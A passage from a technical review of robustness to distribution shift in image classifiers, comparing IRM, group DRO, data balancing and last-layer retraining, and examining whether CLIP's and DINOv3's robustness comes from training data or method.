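The penalty is easy to work out by hand with squared error, $\tfrac{1}{2}(w\Phi - Y)^2$. If a model outputs $c$ for one colour and $-c$ for the other, its gradient in environment $e$ is $c(c - m_e)$, where $m_e$ is 0.8 in one environment and 0.6 in the other. Both gradients are zero only when $c = 0$, which means the model ignores the image. If a model instead outputs $s$ or $-s$ according to shape, the gradient is $s(s - 0.5)$ in both environments, so $s = 0.5$ makes the penalty zero.

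The same arithmetic shows why $\lambda$ matters. The best colour model has $c = 0.7$, with a loss of 0.51 summed over the two environments, against 0.75 for the shape model. The colour model's squared gradients add up to only 0.0098. If these were the only two candidates, $\lambda$ would have to exceed about 25 for IRM to select the shape model. With a smaller value, IRM would select the colour model, as ERM does.

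With a suitable $\lambda$, IRM reached 70.8% on the training environments and 66.9% on the test environment, almost 50 points above ERM's test accuracy. This is strong evidence that a training objective can remove a shortcut without new data, but weaker evidence that a developer could get the same result. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that Arjovsky and colleagues chose IRM's hyperparameters using accuracy on the test environment, and chose ERM's arbitrarily.

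### How many environments IRM needs

IRM depends on the shortcut's strength varying between training environments. If colour had agreed with the label 85% of the time in both environments, it would have met IRM's invariance requirement as easily as shape.

One varying shortcut is a simple case. Arjovsky and colleagues proved a guarantee for linear models with many features, but the number of environments it requires grows with the number of parameters in the representation. They called the theorem pessimistic, since two environments were often enough in their experiments. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found a tighter condition. In their model, each label $y = \pm 1$ comes with two sets of features:

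$$z_c \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I)$$

The features $z_c$ relate to the label in the same way in every environment, but the mean $\mu_e$ and spread $\sigma_e$ of the $d_e$ shortcut features vary. The model receives only a mixture of the two sets of features, with unlimited examples from each of $E$ environments. If the mixture is linear and $E > d_e$, IRM finds the predictor that ignores the shortcuts. If $E \le d_e$, its solution uses them.

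The reason is that shortcuts can be blended so that their variation cancels out. Let $p$ be a direction in the space of shortcut features, chosen so that

$$p \cdot \mu_e = \sigma_e^2\, \tilde\mu \quad \text{for every training environment } e$$

with the same number $\tilde\mu$ each time. The best weight on a Gaussian feature is twice its mean divided by its variance. For the blended feature $p \cdot z_e$, with $p$ of length one, this is $2\tilde\mu$ in every environment, so the blend passes the invariance test although it consists entirely of shortcuts. Each environment contributes one equation and each shortcut feature one unknown, so there is generally a solution until the environments outnumber the shortcuts. Adding the blend to the stable features also lowers the training loss, so IRM will prefer a model that includes it.

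Colored MNIST has two environments and one shortcut, which suits IRM. Photographs and medical scans probably suit it less well, because backgrounds, lighting, cameras and many other features can correlate with the label. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect such data to have far more shortcut features than training environments.

Their result for non-linear models is worse for IRM. They constructed a model that ignores the shortcuts on inputs close to any training environment and uses them everywhere else. It matches the ideal predictor on all but a tiny share of the training data, so it incurs almost no penalty and the IRM objective does little to rule it out. In an environment far enough from the training ones, it behaves like a model trained with ERM on nearly every input, and if the shortcuts are reversed there, it does worse than chance. The proof establishes only that such a model exists,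 and training might never find it.

Rosenfeld and colleagues add that training environments which roughly cover the space of possible environments would rule out this model, but ERM could then be expected to do as well as IRM. If so, IRM cannot replace varied data in the non-linear case. The linear result is more favourable to specialised methods, because a limited number of environments is enough for IRM to discard shortcuts that ERM would still use, provided the shortcuts behave differently across those environments.

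### What the gradient penalty misses

Even with enough environments, the practical version of IRM can accept the wrong model. Kamath and colleagues reduced Colored MNIST to two binary inputs, shape and colour, to solve it exactly. On the original problem, the gradient penalty works as intended. When the correlation between colour and label reverses, the squared-error loss is 0.375 for IRM and 0.985 for ERM, compared with 0.5 for a model that always outputs zero.

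They then made shape the more reliable feature, with 10% of the labels flipped, while colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. In a test environment where colour agreed 10% of the time, the loss was 0.18 for a model that uses only shape, 0.28 for plain training (ERM) and 0.38 for the gradient-penalty version of IRM. The specialised method relied on colour more than plain training did. Adding training environments would not change this as long as colour agreed with the label more than 72% of the time in each.

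The failure comes from replacing the classifier with a single number. The penalty only measures whether scaling all the outputs together would lower the loss. In this example, IRM produces a model that is overconfident when shape and colour agree and underconfident when they disagree, and the two errors cancel in every environment. The harm is limited because all three models predict from shape when it conflicts with colour and differ only in confidence. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on images from this variant, IRM did about as well as ERM rather than worse.

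Sampling noise is another difficulty. Suppose the share of flipped labels in three training environments is 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1% instead of exactly 25%. Shape is then no longer perfectly invariant, and Kamath and colleagues show that strictly enforcing the gradient condition leaves only the model that always outputs zero. A finite $\lambda$ tolerates small deviations, but it must be large enough to penalise the use of colour and small enough to allow the use of shape. They know of no principled way to choose it.

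### Choosing the penalty without the test environment

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz provide a fairer comparison in DomainBed. Their Colored MNIST scores average three very different tests, one for each held-out environment.

| Average accuracy on Colored MNIST (%) | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning on the training domains | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Tuning by leaving one training domain out | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Tuning on the test domain | 58.5 | 70.2 |

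Only the test that holds out the reversed environment resembles the original experiment. In that test's training data, colour is right 85% of the time, so a model that relies on it fails when the correlation reverses. In the other two tests, the reversed environment is part of the training data, and colour agrees with the label only 45% or 50% of the time overall, so ERM should learn shape without any help. If ERM scored 75% on those two tests and 10% on the first, it would average 53.3%, which is close to its actual 52.0%. So on this dataset, training on a sufficiently different environment probably stops the model from relying on colour, which is what IRM was designed to do.

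Tuning on the test domain gave IRM a lead of 11.7 points. If the two methods did equally well when the reversed environment was in training, IRM's lead when that environment was held out would be about 35 points. The next best algorithm, MMD, averaged 63.4%. IRM's advantage is therefore real, but it vanished under tuning on the training domains, which favours models that use the shortcut (they score about 85% on held-back digits, against 75% for models that ignore it). Tuning by leaving one domain out gave IRM a lead of 2.1 points, but both methods scored below the 50% expected from guessing.

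IRM's success on Colored MNIST is also weak evidence of how it would perform on datasets like PACS, where the test images are in a new style. *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Xin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes a *correlation shift*, in which a familiar feature such as colour changes its relation to the label, from a *diversity shift*, in which the feature takes values absent from the training data. It cites earlier work which found that algorithms good at handling one tend to be poor at handling the other. Xin and colleagues designed a form of adversarial training to handle both. On photographs whose backgrounds matched the object's class in training but were random in the test, it scored 72.6% against ERM's 71.9%. That is a very small gain, given that the method was meant to remove this kind of shortcut.

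### Waterbirds and group DRO

Waterbirds is a more natural-looking version of the cow and camel problem. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made the dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The model has to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

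Average accuracy hides the failure here, because images that break the pattern are rare. Sagawa and colleagues therefore divide the data into *groups*, one for each combination of label and shortcut (here, bird and background), and report *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst:

$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_{g}\ acc_g$$

A standard network trained with ERM had an average accuracy of 97.3% but a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. It started from pretrained weights, so pretraining did not stop it from relying on the shortcut.

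Group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, replaces ERM's average with the loss on the worst group:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \hat P_g}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's parameters and $\hat P_g$ is the training examples in group $g$. In practice, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At each step it raises the weight of a group with high loss, then updates the network, multiplying each example's loss by its group's weight.

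Group DRO's results depend heavily on how the groups are chosen. DomainBed uses whole domains as groups, which would not help with the original Colored MNIST problem, because predicting from colour is 80% accurate even in the worse of the two training environments, while predicting from shape is only 75% accurate. If the groups were combinations of label and colour, a model that predicted from colour would get every example wrong in two of them, and group DRO would strongly penalise it.

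Changing the objective was not enough by itself. A large network can memorise its training set, including the 56 waterbirds on land, and once the training loss is near zero in every group, the average loss and the highest group loss are both near zero. CelebA is a set of celebrity portraits in which the task is to recognise blond hair, and only 1,387 of its 162,770 training images show blond men. ERM and group DRO both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% on this dataset.

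Sagawa and colleagues then prevented memorisation with a much stronger penalty on large weights. On Waterbirds this raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 76.9% to 84.6%, but lowered ERM's from 60.0% to 21.3%. A network that cannot fit every example must get some wrong, and under ERM, getting the rarest group wrong adds least to the average loss. As a further correction, they added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of each group with $n_g$ examples, because small groups are easier to overfit. This brought group DRO to 90.5%.

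### Balancing the groups instead

A simpler remedy is to make the groups equally common in training. One can reweight examples from the rarer groups, or *subsample*, by discarding examples until every group is as small as the smallest. Sagawa and colleagues compared group DRO with reweighting. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared group DRO with both reweighting and subsampling. They tried 50 combinations of hyperparameters for each method and ran each combination five times.

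| Worst-group accuracy (%) | ERM | Reweighting | Subsampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues | 63.7 | 88.0 | – | 91.4 |
| Waterbirds, Idrissi and colleagues | 85.5 | 87.6 | 89.1 | 87.1 |
| CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues | 47.8 | 83.3 | – | 88.9 |
| CelebA, Idrissi and colleagues | 79.7 | 84.3 | 85.6 | 86.9 |
| MultiNLI, Sagawa and colleagues | 66.4 | 64.8 | – | 77.7 |
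| MultiNLI, Idrissi and colleagues | 67.6 | 69.6 | 68.9 | 78.0 |
| CivilComments, Idrissi and colleagues | 61.3 | 72.0 | 71.8 | 69.9 |

Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO beat ERM on Waterbirds by 27.7 points in worst-group accuracy, though its average accuracy was 3.5 points lower. Idrissi and colleagues found a worst-group gap of only 1.6 points, mainly because their ERM models did much better. Both teams used the same type of network and selected models by worst-group accuracy on a validation set. The most likely explanation is that Idrissi and colleagues searched a wider range of hyperparameters. Their best ERM model trained on batches of four images, whereas Sagawa and colleagues always used 128. Most of group DRO's original advantage on Waterbirds may therefore have come from comparing it with a poorly tuned baseline, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected of some earlier results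 in domain generalisation.

Subsampling did best on Waterbirds in the later comparison, although its lead over group DRO is within the variation between runs. It keeps 56 images from each of the four groups, so these models trained on only 224 of the 4,795 training images. Idrissi and colleagues say that results like this call into question the advice to "just collect more data". The results are evidence against collecting more of the same mixture, but they are weaker evidence against broad data in general, because every network had already been pretrained on ImageNet and could use what it had learned there. Idrissi and colleagues also suggest another explanation, that the benchmarks may be too easy.

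Group DRO kept a lead of 8.4 points over the next best method on MultiNLI, where the model classifies whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither. The shortcut is that sentences containing words like "never" are often contradictions. Only a small share of the examples contain such words, so a model has to learn other features anyway. Idrissi and colleagues conjecture that balancing is too drastic here because it discards most of the data to remove a mild correlation, while group DRO can adjust the weights gradually. Group DRO's lead on MultiNLI is the best evidence in these experiments that a more elaborate objective can be worth using.

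All of these methods have an advantage that IRM lacks on Colored MNIST, because the test groups in Waterbirds also occur in the training set, only in different proportions. The 56 waterbirds on land provide a little coverage, and the methods work by using it as fully as possible.

### What someone has to know about the shortcut

IRM requires a record of which environment each training example came from, such as the hospital or camera. That record usually exists, and IRM's main attraction is that nobody has to identify the shortcut in advance. For group DRO and group balancing on Waterbirds, someone has to suspect that the background is a shortcut and then label it in every training image.

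The shortcut labels can be imperfect, as long as they are related to the actual shortcut. For CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with one for wearing lipstick, and added four irrelevant attributes such as smiling and glasses. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 78.9%, still far above the 37.8% of ERM under the same settings.

*Just Train Twice* does not use group labels in training. It trains a model briefly with ERM, then trains a second model on data that repeats the examples the first one got wrong many times, on the assumption that the shortcut fails for most of them. Idrissi and colleagues found little benefit over ERM. Averaged over the four datasets in the table, the method's worst-group accuracy was 74.1%, compared with 73.5% for ERM, 78.8% for subsampling and 80.5% for group DRO.

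Group labels mattered more for selecting models than for training them. In all these comparisons, even the ERM results relied on group labels for choosing hyperparameters and deciding when to stop training. When Idrissi and colleagues selected models by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 15.6 points for ERM, 14.9 for group DRO and 10.4 for subsampling. Using group labels in training as well had gained only 5 to 7 points over ERM. Much of the apparent benefit of robust methods therefore comes from knowing what data the model will face and checking how well it handles that data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did not use that knowledge when they tuned IRM on the training domains.

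Retraining only the last layer uses a small amount of such knowledge more directly. Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that networks trained with ERM learn features of both the bird and the background. On this view, the network already has the features needed to recognise a waterbird on land, but its last layer, which combines the features into a prediction, gives too much weight to the land. Their method, deep feature reweighting, first trains the whole network with ERM on all the data, without group labels. It then freezes everything except the last layer and refits that layer on a small dataset in which the groups are equally common. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) describes this second step as just a logistic regression on the network's features.

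The method combines approaches from both sides of the dispute. Ordinary training on plentiful data supplies the features, and a small, deliberately balanced dataset determines which of them the classifier uses. That dataset is close to targeted data, because someone must know the shortcut to assemble it. The method's success also means that a network with poor worst-group accuracy may still have learned the right feature.

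Retraining the last layer can only reweight features that reach that layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, argue that networks sometimes discard important features before then. They fitted a new classifier on features selected from every layer, using balanced data, and report significant improvements in worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks.

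## What made CLIP robust: an experiment separating data from method

The Waterbirds networks' success came partly from features they had learned from ImageNet before the experiment. In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model with much broader pretraining, on 400 million captioned images from the web. It lost far less accuracy under natural shifts than earlier models. Because CLIP also used a different training method from ordinary classifiers, this result alone did not show whether the broad data or the method was responsible.

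### How CLIP works

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) has two networks, one that turns an image into a vector and one that turns text into a vector of the same length. OpenAI's paper *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes the training task as predicting which caption goes with which image. For each image, the model must predict which of 32,768 randomly sampled texts is the match, according to *CLIP*, OpenAI's announcement of the model.

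For a batch of $N$ pairs, with image vectors $u_i$ and caption vectors $v_i$ scaled to length one, the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\ln\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{u_i\cdot v_j/\tau}} + \ln\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{u_j\cdot v_i/\tau}}\right]$$

The product $u_i \cdot v_j$ measures how similar image $i$ is to caption $j$, and $\tau$ sets how strongly the loss responds to differences in similarity. The first term compares an image with every caption in the batch, and the second compares a caption with every image. The loss is called *contrastive* because minimising it moves the vectors of matching pairs together and those of other pairs apart.

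The trained model can classify images *zero-shot*, without further training on examples of the task. To tell dogs from cats, it compares the image's vector with the vectors for "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" and picks the closer one. CLIP matched the ImageNet accuracy of the original ResNet-50 this way, without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images.

CLIP's accuracy also held up better on other test sets. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) note in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* that most ImageNet models score about 12 points lower on ImageNetV2, a re-creation of the ImageNet test set, than on the original, while CLIP scores about 6 points lower. Years of work on robustness methods had produced no comparable gain on ImageNetV2.

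OpenAI conjectured that ordinary models "cheat" by learning whatever improves their score on the benchmark they are trained for. When its researchers used ImageNet to train a linear classifier on CLIP's features, ImageNet accuracy rose by almost 10 points, but average accuracy on seven other datasets did not improve. This suggests that some of what a model learns from ImageNet is useful only on ImageNet, but it does not explain where CLIP's robustness came from.

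### Captions or labels on the same images

Fang and colleagues tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the size of the training set, the distribution it came from, the use of language in training, the use of language at test time, and the contrastive loss. They measured effective robustness, which is how far a model's accuracy under a distribution shift exceeds what its ImageNet accuracy predicts.

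Fang and colleagues ran no new experiment on training set size. They relied on Taori and colleagues' finding, which Miller and colleagues confirmed, that training on a smaller subset of a dataset changes accuracy but not effective robustness. This is the least direct of the five tests, because nobody had tried it on a dataset as large and varied as CLIP's.

Fang and colleagues needed images with both captions and class labels to test the effect of language in training. Many ImageNet photographs come from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and an old release of the dataset lists their web addresses. The researchers used these to recover the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet training images. This text contains the name of the image's class for 94% of the images. They called the new dataset ImageNet-Captions.

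They then trained the same type of image network in two ways, with CLIP's loss on the captions and as an ordinary classifier on the labels. The classifier was much more accurate on ImageNet, at 48.7% against 31.5%, so comparing the two directly would confuse accuracy with robustness. Classifiers trained on only part of the images are a better comparison because their accuracy is closer to that of the caption-trained model.

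| Accuracy (%) | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, 30% of the images | 29.3 | 23.1 | 10.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| Captions, all the images | 31.5 | 24.0 | 10.9 | 2.7 | 9.1 |
| Labels, 40% of the images | 33.8 | 27.6 | 13.0 | 4.7 | 7.9 |

The caption model is the worst of the three on sketches and the best on ObjectNet. Its average over the four shifted test sets is 11.7%, which is about what we would expect from its ImageNet accuracy and falls between the label models' 10.9% and 13.3%. None of the three models is nearly as robust as CLIP.

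The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because the caption models trained for 32 passes over the data and the label models for 90, with different optimisers. These differences probably matter little, since such choices usually move a model along the trend line rather than off it.

A stronger objection is that half a million captions may be too few for a model to learn much from language. Fang and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the text network from OpenAI's CLIP, already trained on all 400 million pairs. Keeping that network fixed and training only a new image network raised ImageNet accuracy from 31.5% to 38.3% but did not improve effective robustness.

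### Web images without a language model

Fang and colleagues next kept the web images and removed most of the language. They used YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million captioned Flickr photos on which CLIP training produces robust models.

They first pretrained a network on the images alone with SimCLR, which teaches a network to give similar vectors to two altered copies of the same picture. They then turned captions into labels by searching them for ImageNet class names, and discarded every image whose caption matched no class or more than one. This left 1.7 million images, on which they fine-tuned the network as an ordinary classifier.

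The resulting model scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the four shifted test sets. A CLIP model with the same type of image network, trained on all the YFCC images and their full captions, scored 37.9% and 19.9%. The two had similar effective robustness. One of the label models trained on ImageNet-Captions scored higher on ImageNet, at 41.2%, but averaged only 17.0% on the shifted test sets.

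The captions still helped because they supplied the classifier's labels, but a simple text search was enough to extract them. The training method also greatly affected accuracy. After one pass over the labelled images, a network with SimCLR pretraining reached 32.1% on ImageNet, while one without it reached only 3.6%.

### Prompts and the contrastive loss

CLIP also uses language at test time, when someone has to phrase the class names. Fang and colleagues tried over a hundred phrasings with an already trained model, including some that surrounded the names with random words. Some phrasings raised effective robustness, but only by making the model less accurate. Blending the model's answers with random guesses had the same effect. Random guessing is equally accurate on every test set, so it narrows the gap between accuracy on ordinary and shifted test sets without making the model more useful.

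To test whether the contrastive loss made CLIP robust, Fang and colleagues examined models pretrained on ImageNet with SimCLR and similar image-only methods. These models had little or no effective robustness. Masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of an image without a contrastive loss, had somewhat more, though much less than CLIP. Fang and colleagues left the reason as an open question, but the difference is a small sign that a training method can matter when the images stay the same.

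### Was it the data alone?

Fang and colleagues concluded that the training distribution was the main cause of CLIP's robustness and that the other four factors contributed little or nothing. They thought captions helped indirectly, because captioned images don't need consistent labels, so developers can train on a much wider range of pictures. The contrastive loss also helped make this broad data usable, since OpenAI found it 4 to 10 times more efficient for zero-shot ImageNet classification than its first approach, generating text from the image.

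Later experiments mostly agree that captions do not explain CLIP's robustness. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports that CLIP models pretrained on YFCC, LAION and several other web collections are robust to ImageNet's natural shifts, while those pretrained on ImageNet-Captions are not. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (Feuer, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) repeats the comparison of captions and labels on a problem with only 100 classes, where both kinds of model become accurate, and again finds no advantage from captions.

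Their results also show how much the source of the training images can matter. A ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet, about 1.2 million images, scored 95.6% on the ordinary test for these 100 classes and averaged 50.5% under four shifts. The same type of network, trained on a similar number of images from several sources, scored 90.8% on the ordinary test and averaged 65.5% under the shifts. The second training set contained only the 100 classes and so had far more images of each, which may explain part of the gain under the shifts.

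Feuer and colleagues reject the view that only data matters. They compared VGG-16, an older network, with VOLO, a much newer one, both trained only on ImageNet. Averaged over three sets of classes, VOLO scored 55.0% on sketches and VGG-16 scored 25.1%. They say VOLO's gains under distribution shifts were not proportional to its gain in ordinary accuracy. However, they used pretrained models, so the training procedures may have differed as well as the architectures.

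Shi and colleagues provide some evidence that the training task matters as well. They compared CLIP models trained on YFCC with SLIP models, which train on the same photographs but add SimCLR's task to CLIP's. After adjusting for accuracy on both ImageNet and YFCC, they found an average effective robustness of −1.3 points for the CLIP models and 3.2 for SLIP. The gain varied between test sets, and they drew no firm conclusion from it, partly because SimCLR's altered pictures may amount to different training data.

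Their objection to using ImageNet as the only ordinary test also applies to the YFCC models. When they controlled for both tests, the average effective robustness of the YFCC models they had trained themselves fell from 2.6 points to 0.8. This suggests that broad data made the models accurate on more kinds of image, without giving them much robustness beyond that. It does not make captions or the loss a better explanation.

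Fang and colleagues also did not establish which property of the training distribution matters. They call the better distribution more diverse, but they did not measure diversity or vary it separately. ImageNet-Captions and YFCC both come from Flickr, so the website cannot explain the difference. ImageNet's makers chose photographs to illustrate particular objects, whereas YFCC contains a wider selection of what people uploaded and is about 32 times larger. Its advantage could come from more subjects, more camera angles, more artistic styles, or some images like those in the tests. CLIP scored 88% on handwritten digits, compared with 99.75% for humans, and OpenAI attributed this weak result to a lack of such images in the pretraining data. This suggests that having training images similar to the test images matters.

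### Why adding a source can dilute robustness

As mentioned earlier, Nguyen and colleagues found that training on an equal mixture of two web sources, YFCC and LAION, gave robustness between that of the two sources alone. If diversity were the important property, combining the sources should have helped. Training set size doesn't explain the result, because the mixture contained 7.5 million pairs from each source, matching the 15 million they had used from each source alone, and the result was the same when they used all 30 million. As they changed the proportions, the models' trend line moved smoothly from one source's line to the other's.

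They explain this with a two-class model similar to Miller and colleagues' toy model. Each example is $x = y\theta + \text{noise}$, where $y = \pm 1$ is the label and $\theta$ is the direction that separates the classes in that dataset. Training on $n$ examples produces a linear classifier that points along $\theta$, plus some random error. If the ordinary test has direction $\theta_1$ and the shifted test $\theta_2$, accuracy on the two tests follows a line on the probit scale with slope

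$$\frac{\cos(\theta_2, \theta)\,\rho_2}{\cos(\theta_1, \theta)\,\rho_1}$$

where $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ measure how clear the signal is in each test. A slope closer to one means a more robust model. The number of training examples cancels out, as does the amount of random error that the training algorithm adds, so only the direction of the training data can change the slope.

A classifier trained on two sources points along a weighted average of their directions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both tests are equally clear. Source A's direction has a component of 0.8 along the ordinary test's direction and 0.2 along the shifted test's, which gives a slope of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Source B's components are 0.6 and 0.45, which gives a slope of 0.75. An equal mixture has a slope of (0.2 + 0.45)/(0.8 + 0.6) = 0.46, so a model trained on both sources is less robust than one trained on B alone, even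 though the mixture is more varied.

An extra source can reduce the slope, and so robustness relative to ordinary accuracy, while still improving accuracy under the shift, because in the same model accuracy on both tests rises with the number of examples. The finding is therefore compatible with that of Dong and colleagues, who measured only accuracy and found that extra source domains raised it.

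The formula also seems to imply that training methods cannot affect robustness, but only because Nguyen and colleagues assume that training recovers the data's own direction $\theta$, apart from random error. A method that discarded a shortcut, as invariant risk minimisation is meant to do, would change the direction the model learns.

Nguyen and colleagues advise testing each source separately on several kinds of shift and giving more weight to the better ones, instead of sampling from everything available. Filtering can also help. LAION's makers took captioned images from a large web crawl and kept only the pairs whose image and text CLIP rated as similar enough. Nguyen and colleagues prove that, in their simple model, filtering with a more robust classifier improves the robustness of a classifier trained on the filtered data. Most of their experiments used at most 15 million pairs, a small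 fraction of CLIP's 400 million, so they are weaker evidence of how sources interact at larger scales.

### DINOv3: training on images alone

*Data or Language Supervision* (2025) provides a larger test, with newer models, of whether robustness needs captions. Liu, Zhang and colleagues trained CLIP and DINO, an image-only method, on the same 10 million web images. CLIP scored 65.8% on ImageNet and 53.0% on ImageNetV2, while DINO scored 66.4% and 53.5%. Captions did help to distinguish similar things, such as car models, on which CLIP scored 74.7% and DINO 54.1%. But both models dropped about 13 points on ImageNetV2, as ordinary ImageNet models do, perhaps because Liu and colleagues fitted a classifier to ImageNet on top of each instead of using CLIP zero-shot. The experiment is therefore little help in explaining why zero-shot CLIP has a smaller drop.

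In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained a much larger image-only model at Meta. During training, one copy of the network sees one crop of a picture and learns to match the outputs of a second copy, which sees a different crop. The second copy is a slowly updated average of the first. The first copy also learns to reconstruct features of hidden patches. Most of the training images came from Instagram. The researchers selected 1.7 billion from a pool of about 17 billion, aiming for balanced coverage of visual concepts. They added images similar to those in chosen datasets, as well as some public datasets, including ImageNet.

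The table compares DINOv3 with two other large image-only models, its predecessor DINOv2 and Web-DINO, and with PEcore, which learned from captioned images. For each model, a linear classifier trained on ImageNet makes predictions from the model's features, so these are not zero-shot results.

| Accuracy (%) | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 87.3 | 81.1 | 65.4 | 66.4 |
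| Web-DINO | 85.9 | 75.6 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| DINOv3 | 88.4 | 91.1 | 71.3 | 79.0 |
| PEcore | 89.3 | 92.2 | 71.9 | 80.2 |

DINOv3 improved on DINOv2 by only 1.1 points on ImageNet, but by 10.0 on renditions, 5.9 on sketches and 12.6 on ObjectNet. It came within about a point of PEcore on all four tests. This level of robustness evidently does not require captions, which supports Fang and colleagues on that point.

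It is unclear how much of DINOv3's gain over DINOv2 came from the data, because the model and the method changed too. DINOv3 has 6.7 billion parameters, compared with 1.1 billion for DINOv2. It also encodes the position of image patches differently, uses a different training schedule, and adds a loss called Gram anchoring, which keeps the relations between patches from degrading during long training. Gram anchoring is aimed at tasks such as outlining objects, and Siméoni and colleagues report that it has only a mild effect on most whole-image tests.

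Model size alone is an unlikely explanation, since Web-DINO has about 7 billion parameters and still did worse than DINOv2 on renditions and sketches. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025) trained Web-DINO on the images from 2 billion captioned web samples, without the selection used for DINOv3's data.

Siméoni and colleagues varied the data separately in one shorter experiment. With the method held fixed, a model trained on their selected mixture scored 72.8% on ObjectNet, and one trained on the unselected pool scored 70.3%. This 2.5-point gain measures the effect of selecting images from one pool, not the difference between DINOv3's data and DINOv2's. They did not report results on renditions or sketches for this experiment.

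## Removing drawings and paintings from CLIP's training data

Broad data could make a model robust in two ways. The model could learn to recognise objects in styles it has never seen (extrapolation), or the training data could already contain the styles used in the test (coverage). Fang and colleagues traced CLIP's robustness to its training data, but their experiments could not distinguish between these explanations. A more direct test is to remove a style from the training data, train CLIP again and measure how much robustness remains.

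### Deleting near-copies of the test images

The simplest coverage explanation is that web data contain near-copies of the test images. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, searched LAION-400M for the closest match to each test image, comparing images by the vectors that a trained CLIP model gives them. About 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch had near-duplicates in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP correctly classified up to 69% of the sketches with near-duplicates, but only 35% of those with no similar counterpart.

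The researchers then made LAION no more similar to the test images than ImageNet is. For each test image $t$, they deleted every training image $x$ for which

$$s(t, x) > \max_{z \in \text{ImageNet}} s(t, z)$$

For ImageNet-Sketch, this rule deleted 8.3 million of the 201 million training images, and CLIP's accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. A model trained on ImageNet with the same accuracy on ordinary images would score about 14% on the sketches, so near-copies explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

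However, the rule left many other drawings in the training data. If the test contains a sketch of a dog, the rule deletes very similar sketches of dogs but keeps sketches of cats. Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledged this, but said that removing every sketch would require a nearly perfect classifier and that it was unclear where the domain ends. For example, a tattoo or a small drawing on an object in a photograph might or might not count.

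### Deleting the whole domain

Largely the same team later built such a classifier for *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). They used it to divide LAION into photographs, *renditions* and ambiguous images. Renditions are drawings, paintings, clip art and other pictures with flat or simplified textures. One researcher labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand, and two others relabelled 3,000 of them as a check. The majority vote agreed with the original label for 93% of those 3,000 images.

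They trained classifiers on 13,000 of the labelled images and set the confidence threshold high enough that 98% of the selections were correct on a validation set. This threshold left almost 64% of LAION in the ambiguous category. They divided the rest into two new training sets, LAION-Natural with 57 million photographs and LAION-Rendition with 16 million renditions. They also ran the classifiers on the data from the 2023 experiment and found that at least 11 million renditions remained after the deletions.

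The test sets also needed cleaning. In a hand-labelled sample of 1,000 "paintings" from DomainNet, 101 were photographs. The team used the same classifiers to remove such images, then trained CLIP models from scratch on four datasets of about 57 million images each.

| Average accuracy on cleaned test sets (%) | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 13 million photographs replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
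| 16 million photographs replaced by renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Replacing 13 million photographs with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on photographs by less than a percentage point. The model trained only on photographs scored 22.0% on renditions in the original test sets, so stray photographs in those tests had inflated its score.

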